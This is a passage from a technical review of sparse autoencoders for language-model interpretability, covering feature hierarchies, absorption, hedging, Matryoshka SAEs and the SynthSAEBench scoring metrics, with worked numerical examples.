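The rules so far affect when features fire and how strongly, but not their directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw every direction at random, so the "golden retriever" direction has no special relation to the "dog" direction or to any other breed's. Earlier toy models used the same kind of hierarchy. *Broken Latents* describes a toy model with four mutually perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, in which the parent must be active whenever the child is.

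In a geometric hierarchy, by contrast, the directions themselves reflect the family relations. Kiho Park and colleagues reported evidence of this in language models in 2024. Two of them later helped develop an SAE based on the finding, described in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025). According to that paper's summary of the finding, a model represents "corgi" as the sum of a vector for "dog" and a vector for what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. The distinguishing vectors for all the breeds lie in one low-dimensional subspace, where they form the corners of a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a pyramid.

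In SynthSAEBench, too, the "golden retriever" activation is a sum of general and specific vectors, and a child's random direction is nearly perpendicular to its parent's. The main difference is that sibling directions don't lie in a shared subspace. They are random, so they are no closer to one another than to any other feature's direction, and only the firing patterns show which features belong together.

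Muchane and colleagues build the subspace into their hierarchical SAE. A top-level SAE keeps the 32 largest latents on each input. Each top-level latent has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 further latents, which works in a subspace of 4 or 8 dimensions. The small SAE runs only when its top-level latent is active, and it keeps only its single largest latent. In the notation used for ordinary SAEs, the reconstruction is

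$$\hat{a} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \left( z_j d_j + \Pi_j^{\text{up}}\, \text{SAE}_j(\Pi_j^{\text{down}} a) \right)$$

where $z_j$ and $d_j$ are the value and direction of top-level latent $j$, and the matrices $\Pi_j^{\text{down}}$ and $\Pi_j^{\text{up}}$ map the activation into the subspace and back. The design thus imposes parent gating and mutual exclusion on the latents, much as SynthSAEBench imposes them on the true features.

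Packing many siblings into a few dimensions forces them to overlap. Sixteen directions in 4 dimensions must have a root-mean-square dot product of at least 0.45 with one another, and 64 directions in 8 dimensions at least 0.33. Exclusion keeps siblings from firing together and interfering, but the overlap still makes one easier to mistake for another. SynthSAEBench does not test this difficulty, and an SAE cannot score higher on it by exploiting a shared subspace, because its data contain none. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso state that they do not model any feature geometry beyond superposition.

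It is less clear how far the results of Muchane and colleagues support the geometric account. They trained their hierarchical SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma 2-2B, an open language model from Google, and got better reconstruction and less absorption than with ordinary TopK SAEs. But each hierarchical SAE also had many more latents than the TopK SAE with the same number of top-level latents, which would help reconstruction whether or not the geometry was right. And in some of the families they found, the lower latent does not represent a kind of the thing above it, as a corgi is a kind of dog. For example, a "divorce" latent was below a "marriage" latent, and a "Stanford" latent was below a "Bay Area" latent.

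### False parents in a real model

If a firing hierarchy were all that mattered, one could find the parents in a real model by checking which latents are always active when a given latent is. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, call this test activation coverage. For a possible parent $p$ and child $c$, it requires

$$\frac{\text{number of inputs on which } p \text{ and } c \text{ both fire}}{\text{number of inputs on which } c \text{ fires}} > \tau$$

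where the threshold $\tau$ is close to 1 for a strict test. Cao and colleagues show that pairs of latents can pass even when their meanings are unrelated.

They trained their SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. One latent fired on 20% of tokens, but they could not identify a meaning from those tokens. Its direction closely matched the one along which the activations varied most. Most of the rarer, interpretable latents had perfect coverage with it, so the test would make it the parent of most of the dictionary.

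Their other example is a more selective latent that responded mainly to time words such as "today" and "morning". Coverage correctly linked it to latents for narrower cases, including one for "Monday". But it also classified a latent for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" as a child, because the time latent fired weakly on those words and the test counts any value above zero as firing.

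To exclude such pairs, Cao and colleagues add a geometric requirement. They train a linear probe to detect when the child latent fires and take the probe's weights as the true direction of the child's concept, $d_c^*$. They then calculate

$$S_{\text{res}} = \min(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p)$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of the child and the parent. The score is high only if both directions help to build the child's concept. The political latent scored much lower than the genuine children of the time latent.

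Relying on geometry alone also leads to errors. For the "Monday" latent, a latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the probe direction better than the time latent did, presumably because "Monday" begins with "Mon". Cao and colleagues therefore require both coverage and alignment. Their Tree SAE gates each child latent by an assigned parent, and its loss rewards each level for improving on the reconstruction from the levels above. It produced more pairs that met both conditions than the other designs they tried, though some of its pairs still failed. The comparison somewhat favors the Tree SAE, since Cao and colleagues designed it to meet the conditions they used for scoring.

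Parent and child features in real models may be almost as close to perpendicular as the random directions in SynthSAEBench. Among pairs with perfect coverage, Cao and colleagues measured a typical dot product between parent and child decoder directions of 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a TopK SAE. Random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions would average about 0.03. This evidence is indirect because Cao and colleagues argue that SAE training itself pushes the two decoder directions apart.

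These examples show that discovering a hierarchy is harder in a real model than in the benchmark. They do not show that GPT-2's own features include false parents, because they all concern latents, which can fire wrongly. The most frequent feature in SynthSAEBench-16k fires on 40% of samples, so it would cover an unrelated feature only about 40% of the time, far too little to pass a strict test. No feature in the benchmark accompanies nearly everything, as one latent did in GPT-2. A method that infers parents from firing alone would therefore probably do better on SynthSAEBench than on a language model. Even on the benchmark, it would need a way to distinguish parents from grandparents, because "animal" covers "golden retriever" as completely as "dog" does.

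## How hierarchies lead sparse autoencoders to the wrong features

An SAE can reconstruct hierarchical data perfectly and still learn the wrong features. The best-known case is absorption, in which a child's latent takes over its parent's direction. A family of five features is enough to show why absorption lowers the training loss.

### Absorption in a small family

Suppose the parent feature "animal" fires on 20% of samples and has four mutually exclusive child features that each fire on 2%. All five feature directions are perpendicular, and every firing has strength 1. The parent then fires alone on 12% of samples and with one child on 8%.

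If each feature has its own latent, a sample with a child activates two latents. The average number of active latents is

$$0.12 \times 1 + 0.08 \times 2 = 0.28$$

Under absorption, the latent for child $i$ has the decoder direction $d_P + d_i$, where $d_P$ is the parent's direction, and the parent's latent fires only when no child is present. Every sample with an animal in it now needs one latent:

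$$0.12 \times 1 + 0.08 \times 1 = 0.20$$

Both versions reconstruct every sample exactly, so a loss that rewards sparsity favors absorption. The encoder can easily produce this pattern. If the parent latent's encoder weights are $d_P - \sum_i d_i$, their dot product with the activation is 1 when the parent fires alone and 0 when a child fires too.

The parent's latent has the correct decoder direction but fires on only 12 of every 20 samples where the parent is active, a recall of 0.6. It never fires when the parent is inactive, so its precision is 1 and its F1 is 0.75. Each child's latent fires on exactly the right samples, but its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with both the child's true direction and the parent's.

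The parent's recall equals the share of its firings that occur without an absorbing child. In SynthSAEBench-16k, only about 11% of a root's firings occur without a child, so full absorption by all four children would reduce a typical root's recall to about 0.11 and its F1 to 0.2. Level 1 parents almost never fire without a child, so their latents would detect almost nothing.

*A is for Absorption* proves the general point for one parent and one child. The proof introduces a degree of absorption $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with encoder weights $d_P - \delta d_C$ for the parent's latent and a decoder direction $d_C + \delta d_P$ for the child's. Reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. When both features fire, the two latents have values $1 - \delta$ and 1, so an L1 penalty falls steadily until absorption is complete. The proof allows the child's decoder direction to grow longer as $\delta$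 rises. If decoder directions must have length 1, the child's latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$ to compensate, and the sum becomes

$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

This still falls all the way, but only from 2 to 1.41.

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty to reduce, but absorption still helps it by freeing part of its latent quota for other features. *A is for Absorption* tested this with a BatchTopK SAE that could use 2 latents per sample on average. The data had 12 features, including one parent-child pair, and the SAE absorbed the parent. From the published probabilities, about 2.14 features fired per sample, and absorption cut the number of latents needed to 1.9, so the quota was large enough only with absorption. With a quota above 2.14, the SAE could reconstruct this data perfectly with or without absorption, and the loss would not favor either solution. SAEs on language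 models rarely have that much room, because they have fewer latents than the model has features.

### Why varying strengths matter

With fixed strengths, one latent can stand in for a parent and child without any error. But if the strengths vary independently, a single latent pointing along $d_P + d_C$ cannot match both. The best it can do leaves a squared error of

$$\frac{(c_P - c_C)^2}{2}$$

where $c_P$ and $c_C$ are the two strengths. If both have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $s$, this averages $s^2$. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, silencing the parent's latent therefore pays only when $\lambda$ exceeds $s^2$. With fixed strengths it pays for any positive $\lambda$.

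The scaling rule in SynthSAEBench reduces the error from absorption, because one latent can represent a shared change in the strength of parent and child by firing more strongly. Only the child's own variation causes error, so the average error falls to about $s^2/2$. In SynthSAEBench-16k this is less than 1% of the squared length of a typical parent-child pair, so the variation in strength does little to discourage absorption there.

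An SAE can also compromise by firing the parent's latent weakly as a correction. *A is for Absorption* calls this partial absorption and produced it by letting the parent's strength vary slightly:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

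The values in the table fit the formulas above with $\delta = 0.78$. The parent's latent outputs $c_P - 0.78\,c_C$, or zero if that is negative, and the child's latent fires at about $\sqrt{1 + 0.78^2} = 1.27$. Partial absorption harms detection less than full absorption, since a value of 0.22 still counts as firing, but a TopK quota or a JumpReLU threshold could easily remove such a weak value.

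Absorption also occurs without a strict hierarchy. In another run, the child fired with the parent 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time. The parent's latent still dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 when both were present.

### From four features to a language model

The main toy experiment in *A is for Absorption* shows that a feature hierarchy can cause absorption. It used four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an L1 SAE with four latents. One feature fired on 25% of samples and the others on 5% each. When all four fired independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. The experimenters then changed only the hierarchy, making one of the rarer features fire only when the common one did while keeping its overall rate at 5%. The SAE absorbed that pair but still learned the two independent features correctly.

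The same researchers also studied a real model, Gemma 2-2B, using spelling, because every token has a known first letter. The token "short" always starts with S, so "starts with S" acts as a parent of "short". They trained logistic probes to detect first letters in the model's activations and compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on the model. No SAE latent matched the probes.

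In one layer 3 SAE, latent 6510 had an F1 of 0.81 for detecting words that start with S, but it did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually did, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

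The researchers then set each latent to zero in turn and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter changed. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on "short". When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. This is stronger evidence than just observing that the expected latent didn't fire, because it shows that the wrong latent carried the information and that the model used it.

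"A is for Absorption" measured how common absorption was by counting the tokens on which the first-letter probe was right, the main first-letter latents were silent, and one other latent aligned with the probe had a dominant effect on the output. Such cases appeared in every SAE tested, including SAEs trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and were more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low, since it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. The method also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2-2B, because in later layers the model has moved the spelling information to another token. First letters are only one kind of hierarchy, so the rates may not carry over to concepts such as "animal" and "dog".

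### Hedging in narrow autoencoders

Absorption requires a latent for the child feature. If the SAE is too narrow to have one, it tends to mix some of the child's direction into the parent's latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) named this effect hedging and traced it to the reconstruction error.

In the simplest experiment, an SAE with a single latent had to represent two features, a parent and its child. The parent fired on 25% of samples, and the child fired on a fifth of those. Ideally the latent would have represented only the parent, but it learned a mixture in which the child's component was about a quarter the size of the parent's.

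A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. Let the latent's direction lie at an angle $\theta$ from the parent's direction towards the child's, and ignore offsets and thresholds. If the parent fires alone with probability $q_1$ and with the child with probability $q_2$, the squared error is lowest at

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2 q_2}{q_1}$$

Here $q_1 = 0.20$ and $q_2 = 0.05$, so $\theta$ is 13.3 degrees and the child's component is 0.24 times the parent's. The best angle is above zero if the two features ever fire together, because adding a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the child's direction reduces the error on joint samples in proportion to $\varepsilon$ but increases the error on parent-only samples only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$.

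For the five-feature family with only one latent, the same method gives a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the parent and 0.10 to each child. The average squared error falls only from 0.080 to 0.072, and the latent still fires whenever the parent does. Hedging does little harm here, but it can do more harm when features are merely correlated, because the latent may then respond to the second feature when the first is absent.

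Chanin and colleagues also tested an SAE with one latent on two correlated features. When the correlation was positive, a strong L1 penalty prevented hedging, because a latent that mixed the two features would have fired more often. When it was negative, the latent picked up a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty did not prevent this. An SAE with two latents recovered both features in either case.

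| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Reconstruction error with too few latents |
| Relation between features | Hierarchy, or close to it | Any correlation, including a hierarchy |
| Latents available | One for each feature | One for only some of the features |
| Effect on the encoder and decoder | Different in each | Roughly the same mixture in both |
| Effect of a wider SAE | Worse | Better |

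The last row shows that choosing an SAE's width means trading one problem against the other. SynthSAEBench-16k makes both likely, because an SAE with the recommended 4,096 latents has too few to represent all 16,384 features but enough to represent both features in many parent-child pairs.

Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 new latents to trained SAEs on Gemma 2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B and continuing training. If an old latent had been mixing in a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should shift away from that feature. They measured how much of each shift lay in the space spanned by the new latents' decoder directions and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. The result was above zero at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and was much higher at 4,096 and below. Part of this difference may come from the method,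 since adding 64 latents enlarges the narrowest SAE by half and the widest by only 0.1%.

In one case, a single added latent came to represent CSS style sheets in HTML. The old latent that changed most had represented "rel", an attribute used mainly to link to style sheets. Hedging should affect related pairs like this one.

### Too few active latents

An SAE can also have enough latents but be allowed to activate too few of them. In the five-feature family, suppose an SAE has the five correct directions but can activate only 0.20 latents per sample on average. Whenever a child and its parent fire together, it must leave out one of them, which gives an average squared error of 0.08. The absorbed version activates the same number of latents and has no error.

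Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that ordinary correlations have a similar effect. They used five features, two of which were active on average, and an SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered them all. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but limited its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and four of its latents took on part of the fifth feature's direction. The sign of the added part matched the sign of the correlation between the features. They also proved that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low, so a better starting point cannot solve the problem.

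A larger experiment had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the correct features, and one with an L0 of 18 still learned many of them, but in an SAE with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. Yet the SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary when it was also limited to an L0 of 5. Researchers often rank SAE designs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which in this case would rank the mixed latents above the correct features.

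The direction in which L0 changes during training also matters. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with an L0 of 20 and lowered it to 11, the SAE learned the correct features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents remained wrong.

The true L0 is unknown for a real model. One proposal is to estimate it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, since latents that mix in the same features become more alike. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and k-sparse probes also performed best around that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100 and may therefore be too sparse.

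The figure of 200 is only a rough guide. For one Gemma layer, the average hardly changed over a wide range of L0 values. *A is for Absorption* found that Gemma Scope's first-letter latents had their highest F1 at an L0 between about 25 and 100, depending on the layer. The best L0 also varied between letters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the same L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

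### When children collapse into a shared direction

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ask when an SAE would represent a group of children by their parent alone, keeping the parent's direction but losing the differences between the children. They also call this absorption, but in *A is for Absorption* the term refers to a different failure, in which the parent's latent misses samples and the children's latents remain.

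Their data also has a different structure. The parent isn't a separate feature. Each child $i$ has the direction

$$u_i = v + \alpha r_i$$

where $v$ is a direction common to the whole family, $r_i$ is specific to the child, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the specific part. The vectors $v$ and $r_i$ all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Several children can fire together. If $k$ of them do, the activation is $k$ times $v$ plus $\alpha$ times the sum of their specific directions.

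Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of coding this activation when each active latent costs $\lambda$. Using one latent per child gives perfect reconstruction at a total cost of $\lambda k$. Using a single latent for $v$ costs $\lambda$ but loses all the specific parts, which adds a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single latent is at least as cheap when

$$\alpha^2 k + \lambda \le \lambda k$$

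which gives the boundary

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

For example, with three active children and $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the boundary is at $\lambda = 0.375$. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the loss is 0.90 with separate latents and 1.05 with the shared one. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the losses are 1.50 and 1.25, so the shared latent gives the lower loss.

When only one child is active, separate coding is always better, because both options use one latent and the child's own latent introduces no error. The boundary therefore does not apply to families with mutually exclusive children, including those in SynthSAEBench-16k.

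Zhang and colleagues checked the formula on 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$. For each, they generated 20,000 samples, calculated both costs directly, and found the penalty at which the shared latent had the lower cost on half of the samples with at least two active children. The formula was never off by more than 5.3%. This is a weak test because they derived the formula from the same two costs, and its only approximation is using the most common value of $k$ for all samples. Training TopK SAEs was a harder test, and the change came within one latent of the predicted quota in 12 of 16 cases. The four exceptions all involved the largest families, with 16 children, where the SAEs learned the shared direction along with some child-specific ones.

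For real SAEs, they assembled families such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear, from WordNet, a database that groups nouns by kind. They calculated a boundary for each family from the activations of Pythia-160m, using the number of children in place of the unknown $k$. A higher boundary should mean less collapse. In a preregistered test, they measured collapse as the share of a family's words that had the same strongest latent. They expected a correlation of −0.6 or lower between boundary and collapse across 50 families, but found +0.41. They attribute much of this to family size, because two words from a small family are more likely to share a latent by chance.

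They then developed another measure on the same families. The measure is how closely the SAE's decoder directions match the family's shared direction, minus how closely they match the individual children. They fixed the method before applying it to new families. Controlling for family size, the measure's correlation with the boundary was −0.605 at layer 6 (75 families) and −0.914 at layer 11 (41 families). None of 500 sets of randomly assembled families gave a correlation as strong at either layer.

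Testing on new families protects against a method that fits only the original 50, but it does not show that the trade-off between sparsity and error causes the correlation. The correlation could also arise because an SAE's directions match individual members better than their average when the members of a family lie far apart. Zhang and colleagues also had to define the shared direction differently at the two layers, and the layer 6 definition did not beat the random families at layer 11. Adding the parent direction to the model's activations increased its preference for the parent category, but adding a child's direction had the same median effect. The experiment therefore suggests that the family as a whole plays a role, but it does not distinguish the parent's effect from that of its children.

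### Matryoshka autoencoders

The main remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several SAEs of increasing size inside one another. The smallest uses only the first few latents, the next uses those and some more, and so on. The loss adds up their reconstruction errors:

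$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|a - \hat{a}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of sizes, $\hat{a}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the auxiliary term, as in an ordinary SAE.

The five-feature family shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest SAE contains only the parent's latent. With correct coding, it misses the child on 8% of samples, so its average squared error is 0.08. With absorption, it misses both parent and child on those samples, which doubles the error to 0.16. If each active latent also adds $\lambda$ to the loss at both sizes, absorption reduces the total penalty by $0.16\lambda$. Absorption therefore lowers the overall loss only when $\lambda$ is above 0.5, whereas in an ordinary SAE any positive $\lambda$ is enough.

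Bussmann and colleagues tested the Matryoshka SAE on a small tree of features in 20 dimensions. Each SAE had as many latents as there were features, and the sizes of the nested SAEs were drawn at random at each training step. In the ordinary SAE, the parent's latent stopped firing when a child was active, and the children's decoder directions overlapped strongly with the parent's. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent's latent stayed active, and the learned directions were nearly the true ones, with small overlaps remaining. This shows that the nested loss can work when the SAE has the right number of latents. They also measured less absorption with the Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2-2B, where the right number is unknown.

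The improvement comes with slightly worse reconstruction and somewhat longer training. The inner SAEs also hedge because they are narrow. The smallest SAE in the five-feature example can reduce its error from 0.080 to 0.072 by mixing the children into the parent's latent, as any SAE with one latent would.

Chanin and colleagues try to balance absorption and hedging by giving each inner SAE's loss a weight. Absorption adds a negative amount of the child's direction to the parent's encoder weights and hedging adds a positive amount, so the right loss weight can make them cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner loss gave nearly perfect features. On Gemma 2-2B, they used five nested sizes and multiplied the loss weight by a constant factor at each step inwards. A factor of about 0.75 beat both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several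 SAEBench metrics. But the best factor differed between two metrics that should measure the same ability, and they could not explain why. They also show that one loss weight can't always balance every parent and child in a level.

*HiPACE* predicts another problem when several children fire together. If the first latent already represents the shared direction, each further latent adds a penalty of $\lambda$ but removes only $\alpha^2$ of error. Child-specific detail is therefore lost once $\lambda$ exceeds $\alpha^2$, whereas an ordinary SAE with three active children keeps it until $\lambda$ exceeds $1.5\alpha^2$. The prediction depends on the first latent aligning with the shared direction, which the training loss does not guarantee.

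Nesting also does not make the learned features reproducible. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the early latents may be general and useful in every run but still differ between runs, and that they can also change with the sparsity level.

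## Scoring recovery against the true features

SynthSAEBench scores an SAE on its reconstructions, on its decoder directions and on when its latents fire. An SAE with absorption can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Suppose the data has four features with perpendicular directions: "animal", its mutually exclusive children "dog" and "bird", and an unrelated feature, "vehicle". Every firing has strength 1 and there is no offset. Of ten samples, two contain an animal alone, three a dog, one a bird, two a vehicle, and two nothing. An SAE with three latents has absorbed "animal" into its latent for "dog" and has no latent for "bird":

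| Latent | Decoder direction | Fires on | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | animal | animal alone, bird | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 animal + 0.6 dog | dog | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.96 vehicle + 0.28 bird | vehicle | 0.96 |
| 3 | (same direction) | bird | 0.28 |

### Explained variance

Explained variance compares the average squared error of the reconstruction with the variance of the activations:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|a\|_2^2 - \|\mathbb{E}\,a\|_2^2}$$

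In the example, the average squared length of an activation is 1.2 and the squared length of the average activation is 0.5, so the variance is 0.7. The squared error is 0.04 on each dog sample, 0.08 on each vehicle sample and 0.92 on the bird sample. The total over all samples is 1.20, or 0.12 per sample, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.12/0.7 = 0.83.

Most of that error comes from the missing bird latent, and only a tenth comes from absorption. Three correct latents for "animal", "dog" and "vehicle" would have a slightly higher explained variance, 0.86, but they would fire 11 times over the ten samples, while the absorbing SAE fires 9 times. If the correct latents were limited to 9 firings, they would have to leave out two features, and their explained variance would fall to 0.57. At equal sparsity, explained variance thus has the same bias towards wrong features as the reconstruction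 error in *Sparse but Wrong*.

### Mean correlation coefficient and uniqueness

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares directions. It starts from the absolute cosine similarity between every decoder direction and every true feature:

| | animal | dog | bird | vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Latent 2 is closest to "animal", but pairing them would leave latent 1 with a similarity of 0. The best pairing gives "animal" to latent 1, "dog" to latent 2 and "vehicle" to latent 3. With $L$ latents and $N$ features,

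$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

where $w_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$. Here it is (1 + 0.6 + 0.96)/3 = 0.85. The score that Sharkey and his co-authors used in 2022 did not require one-to-one pairs, so one latent could count for several features.

MCC measures the accuracy of the decoder directions and doesn't depend on the encoder. One of the degraded SAEs that Chanin uses as controls is a trained SAE with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. Shuffling can't change MCC, because the set of directions stays the same. In the example, moving each direction to the next latent leaves MCC at 0.85, but explained variance drops below zero. Because MCC uses absolute values, a latent that points exactly away from its feature also gets a perfect score.

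Uniqueness measures duplication among the latents. It matches each latent to its closest feature, this time allowing repeats, and divides the number of different features matched by the number of latents. Latents 1 and 2 are both closest to "animal", so uniqueness is 2/3. A low value can be a sign of absorption, as it is here, but a high value doesn't mean the matches are close.

### Precision, recall and F1

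The remaining scores treat each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present. Recall is the share of the feature's firings on which the latent also fires. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The harmonic mean is low if either one is low. Matching by cosine similarity gives the following:

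| Latent | Matched feature | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | vehicle | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mean | | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count any value above zero as a firing, so latent 3's weak response of 0.28 to the bird lowers its precision. A cut-off of 0.5 would raise its F1 to 1 and the mean to 0.78 without any change to the SAE. The zero cut-off probably lowers scores most for L1 SAEs, which have no quota or learned threshold to remove weak values.

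The paper's definition of when a true feature fires is also slightly ambiguous. It counts a feature as firing when $z_i = 1$, which taken literally includes children that the hierarchy rules later switch off. No detector could find those children in the activation, so if they counted, logistic probes could not get near-perfect scores on the benchmark, as they do. The code must therefore use only the firings that remain after the rules are applied, which agrees with the documentation's wording.

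### Two ways to match a latent for F1

Latent 2 has an F1 of 0.67 as a detector of "animal", but it fires on exactly the samples that contain a dog. Matching latents to features by how strongly their firings correlate would pair it with "dog", give it an F1 of 1, and raise the mean F1 from 0.71 to 0.82.

The SynthSAEBench paper defines the best match by cosine similarity. In his later audit of SAE metrics, Chanin instead describes F1 as matching each latent to its "best-correlated" feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, like Decode Research, write only "best-matching" in their code documentation, which could mean either. The audit presents F1 as a score that SynthSAEBench provides, so "best-correlated" may be loose wording for the same calculation. Anyone comparing F1 values across papers should still check the code.

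The choice matters most under absorption. When a child's latent has fully absorbed the parent feature, it points along the sum of both features' contributions. Parents in SynthSAEBench-16k have slightly higher mean strengths than their children, so the latent's direction is marginally closer to the parent's. Cosine matching would therefore score the latent against the parent. If the child accounts for a quarter of the parent's firings, a latent that detects the child perfectly would get an F1 of only 0.4.

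Uniqueness indicates how often this happens. BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 25 have a uniqueness of 0.98, so very few of their latents share a closest feature. Such mismatches must therefore be rare in those SAEs, except where the parent has no latent of its own.

### What random directions would score

Random directions have an MCC of about 0.15, because the matching step pairs each latent with a close match from 16,384 features. A random latent's best match is about as close as a random feature's nearest neighbour, so the estimate of $\rho_{mm}$ applies here too. The approximate formula gave 0.16, but a more exact calculation gives 0.15: the largest of 16,384 normal draws averages about 4.1 standard deviations from zero, which is then divided by $\sqrt{768}$. Some of the 4,096 latents have the same best match, so some must be paired with their second-best feature, but this lowers the average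 by only about 0.001.

The floor for MCC on SynthSAEBench-16k is therefore about 0.15. An MCC of 0.76 is about 72% of the way from the floor to a perfect score. Small toy models have much higher floors. With 20 latents and 20 features in 20 dimensions, random directions would score roughly 0.4, so MCC values from models of different sizes are not comparable.

Uniqueness has an even higher floor. If 4,096 latents each pick one of 16,384 features at random, they pick about

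$$16{,}384\,(1 - e^{-1/4}) \approx 3{,}624$$

different ones, which gives a uniqueness of 0.88. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, score 0.83 at an L0 of 25. Their latents thus crowd around the same features more than random directions would.

A latent that fires on every sample is a useful baseline for F1. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the feature's firing probability $p$, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. This is 0.57 for the benchmark's most frequent feature, which fires on 40% of samples, but 0.02 for a feature that fires on 1%. Most of the benchmark's features fire on less than 1% of samples, so a high mean F1 is hard to reach by chance.

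### Fewer latents than features

An SAE with 4,096 latents can match at most a quarter of the 16,384 true features. MCC divides by the number of latents or the number of features, whichever is smaller, and F1 is an average over latents, so neither score penalises the SAE for the 12,288 unmatched features. In the example, the lack of a "bird" latent does not lower MCC or recall, and it affects F1 only because latent 3 responds weakly to birds.

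Chanin shows that a perfect score is possible at this width by constructing an oracle whose decoder contains the first 4,096 true directions and whose encoder returns their exact strengths. Its MCC and F1 are both 1. An oracle built from the 4,096 rarest features would also score 1 on both, but it would explain less than a tenth of the variance. MCC and F1 measure the quality of an SAE's latents, but explained variance is needed to show whether they cover much of the data.

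Perfect features would not maximise explained variance either. Chanin's oracle has an explained variance of about 0.76, by an independent estimate from the benchmark's settings, because the roughly nine active features it leaves out carry nearly a quarter of the variance. At the oracle's L0 of about 25, trained BatchTopK SAEs reach 0.79 and Matching Pursuit SAEs 0.84. Both must be capturing parts of features outside the top 4,096, most likely by mixing several features in one latent.

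The reconstruction loss can favour mixtures of features even when every latent fires perfectly. In the comments on *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, the post's author describes training a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true feature strengths, which gave an MCC of only about 0.87. Hedging explains part of the shortfall. About 1,700 of the 4,096 features are level 2 parents whose four children have no latents. When such a parent fires, one of its children nearly always fires too, so the decoder direction with the lowest error is the parent's direction plus about a quarter of each child's. This mixture has a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the parent's direction. Over all 4,096 latents, however, this effect would reduce MCC only to about 0.96, so there must be another cause. Parents and children fire together so regularly that training may have trouble separating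 their directions, even given their exact strengths.

0.87 is therefore a more realistic maximum than 1 for an SAE trained with the usual loss. The author doubts that an SAE this narrow could score higher without a different reconstruction loss.

### Recovering a direction and recovering a firing pattern

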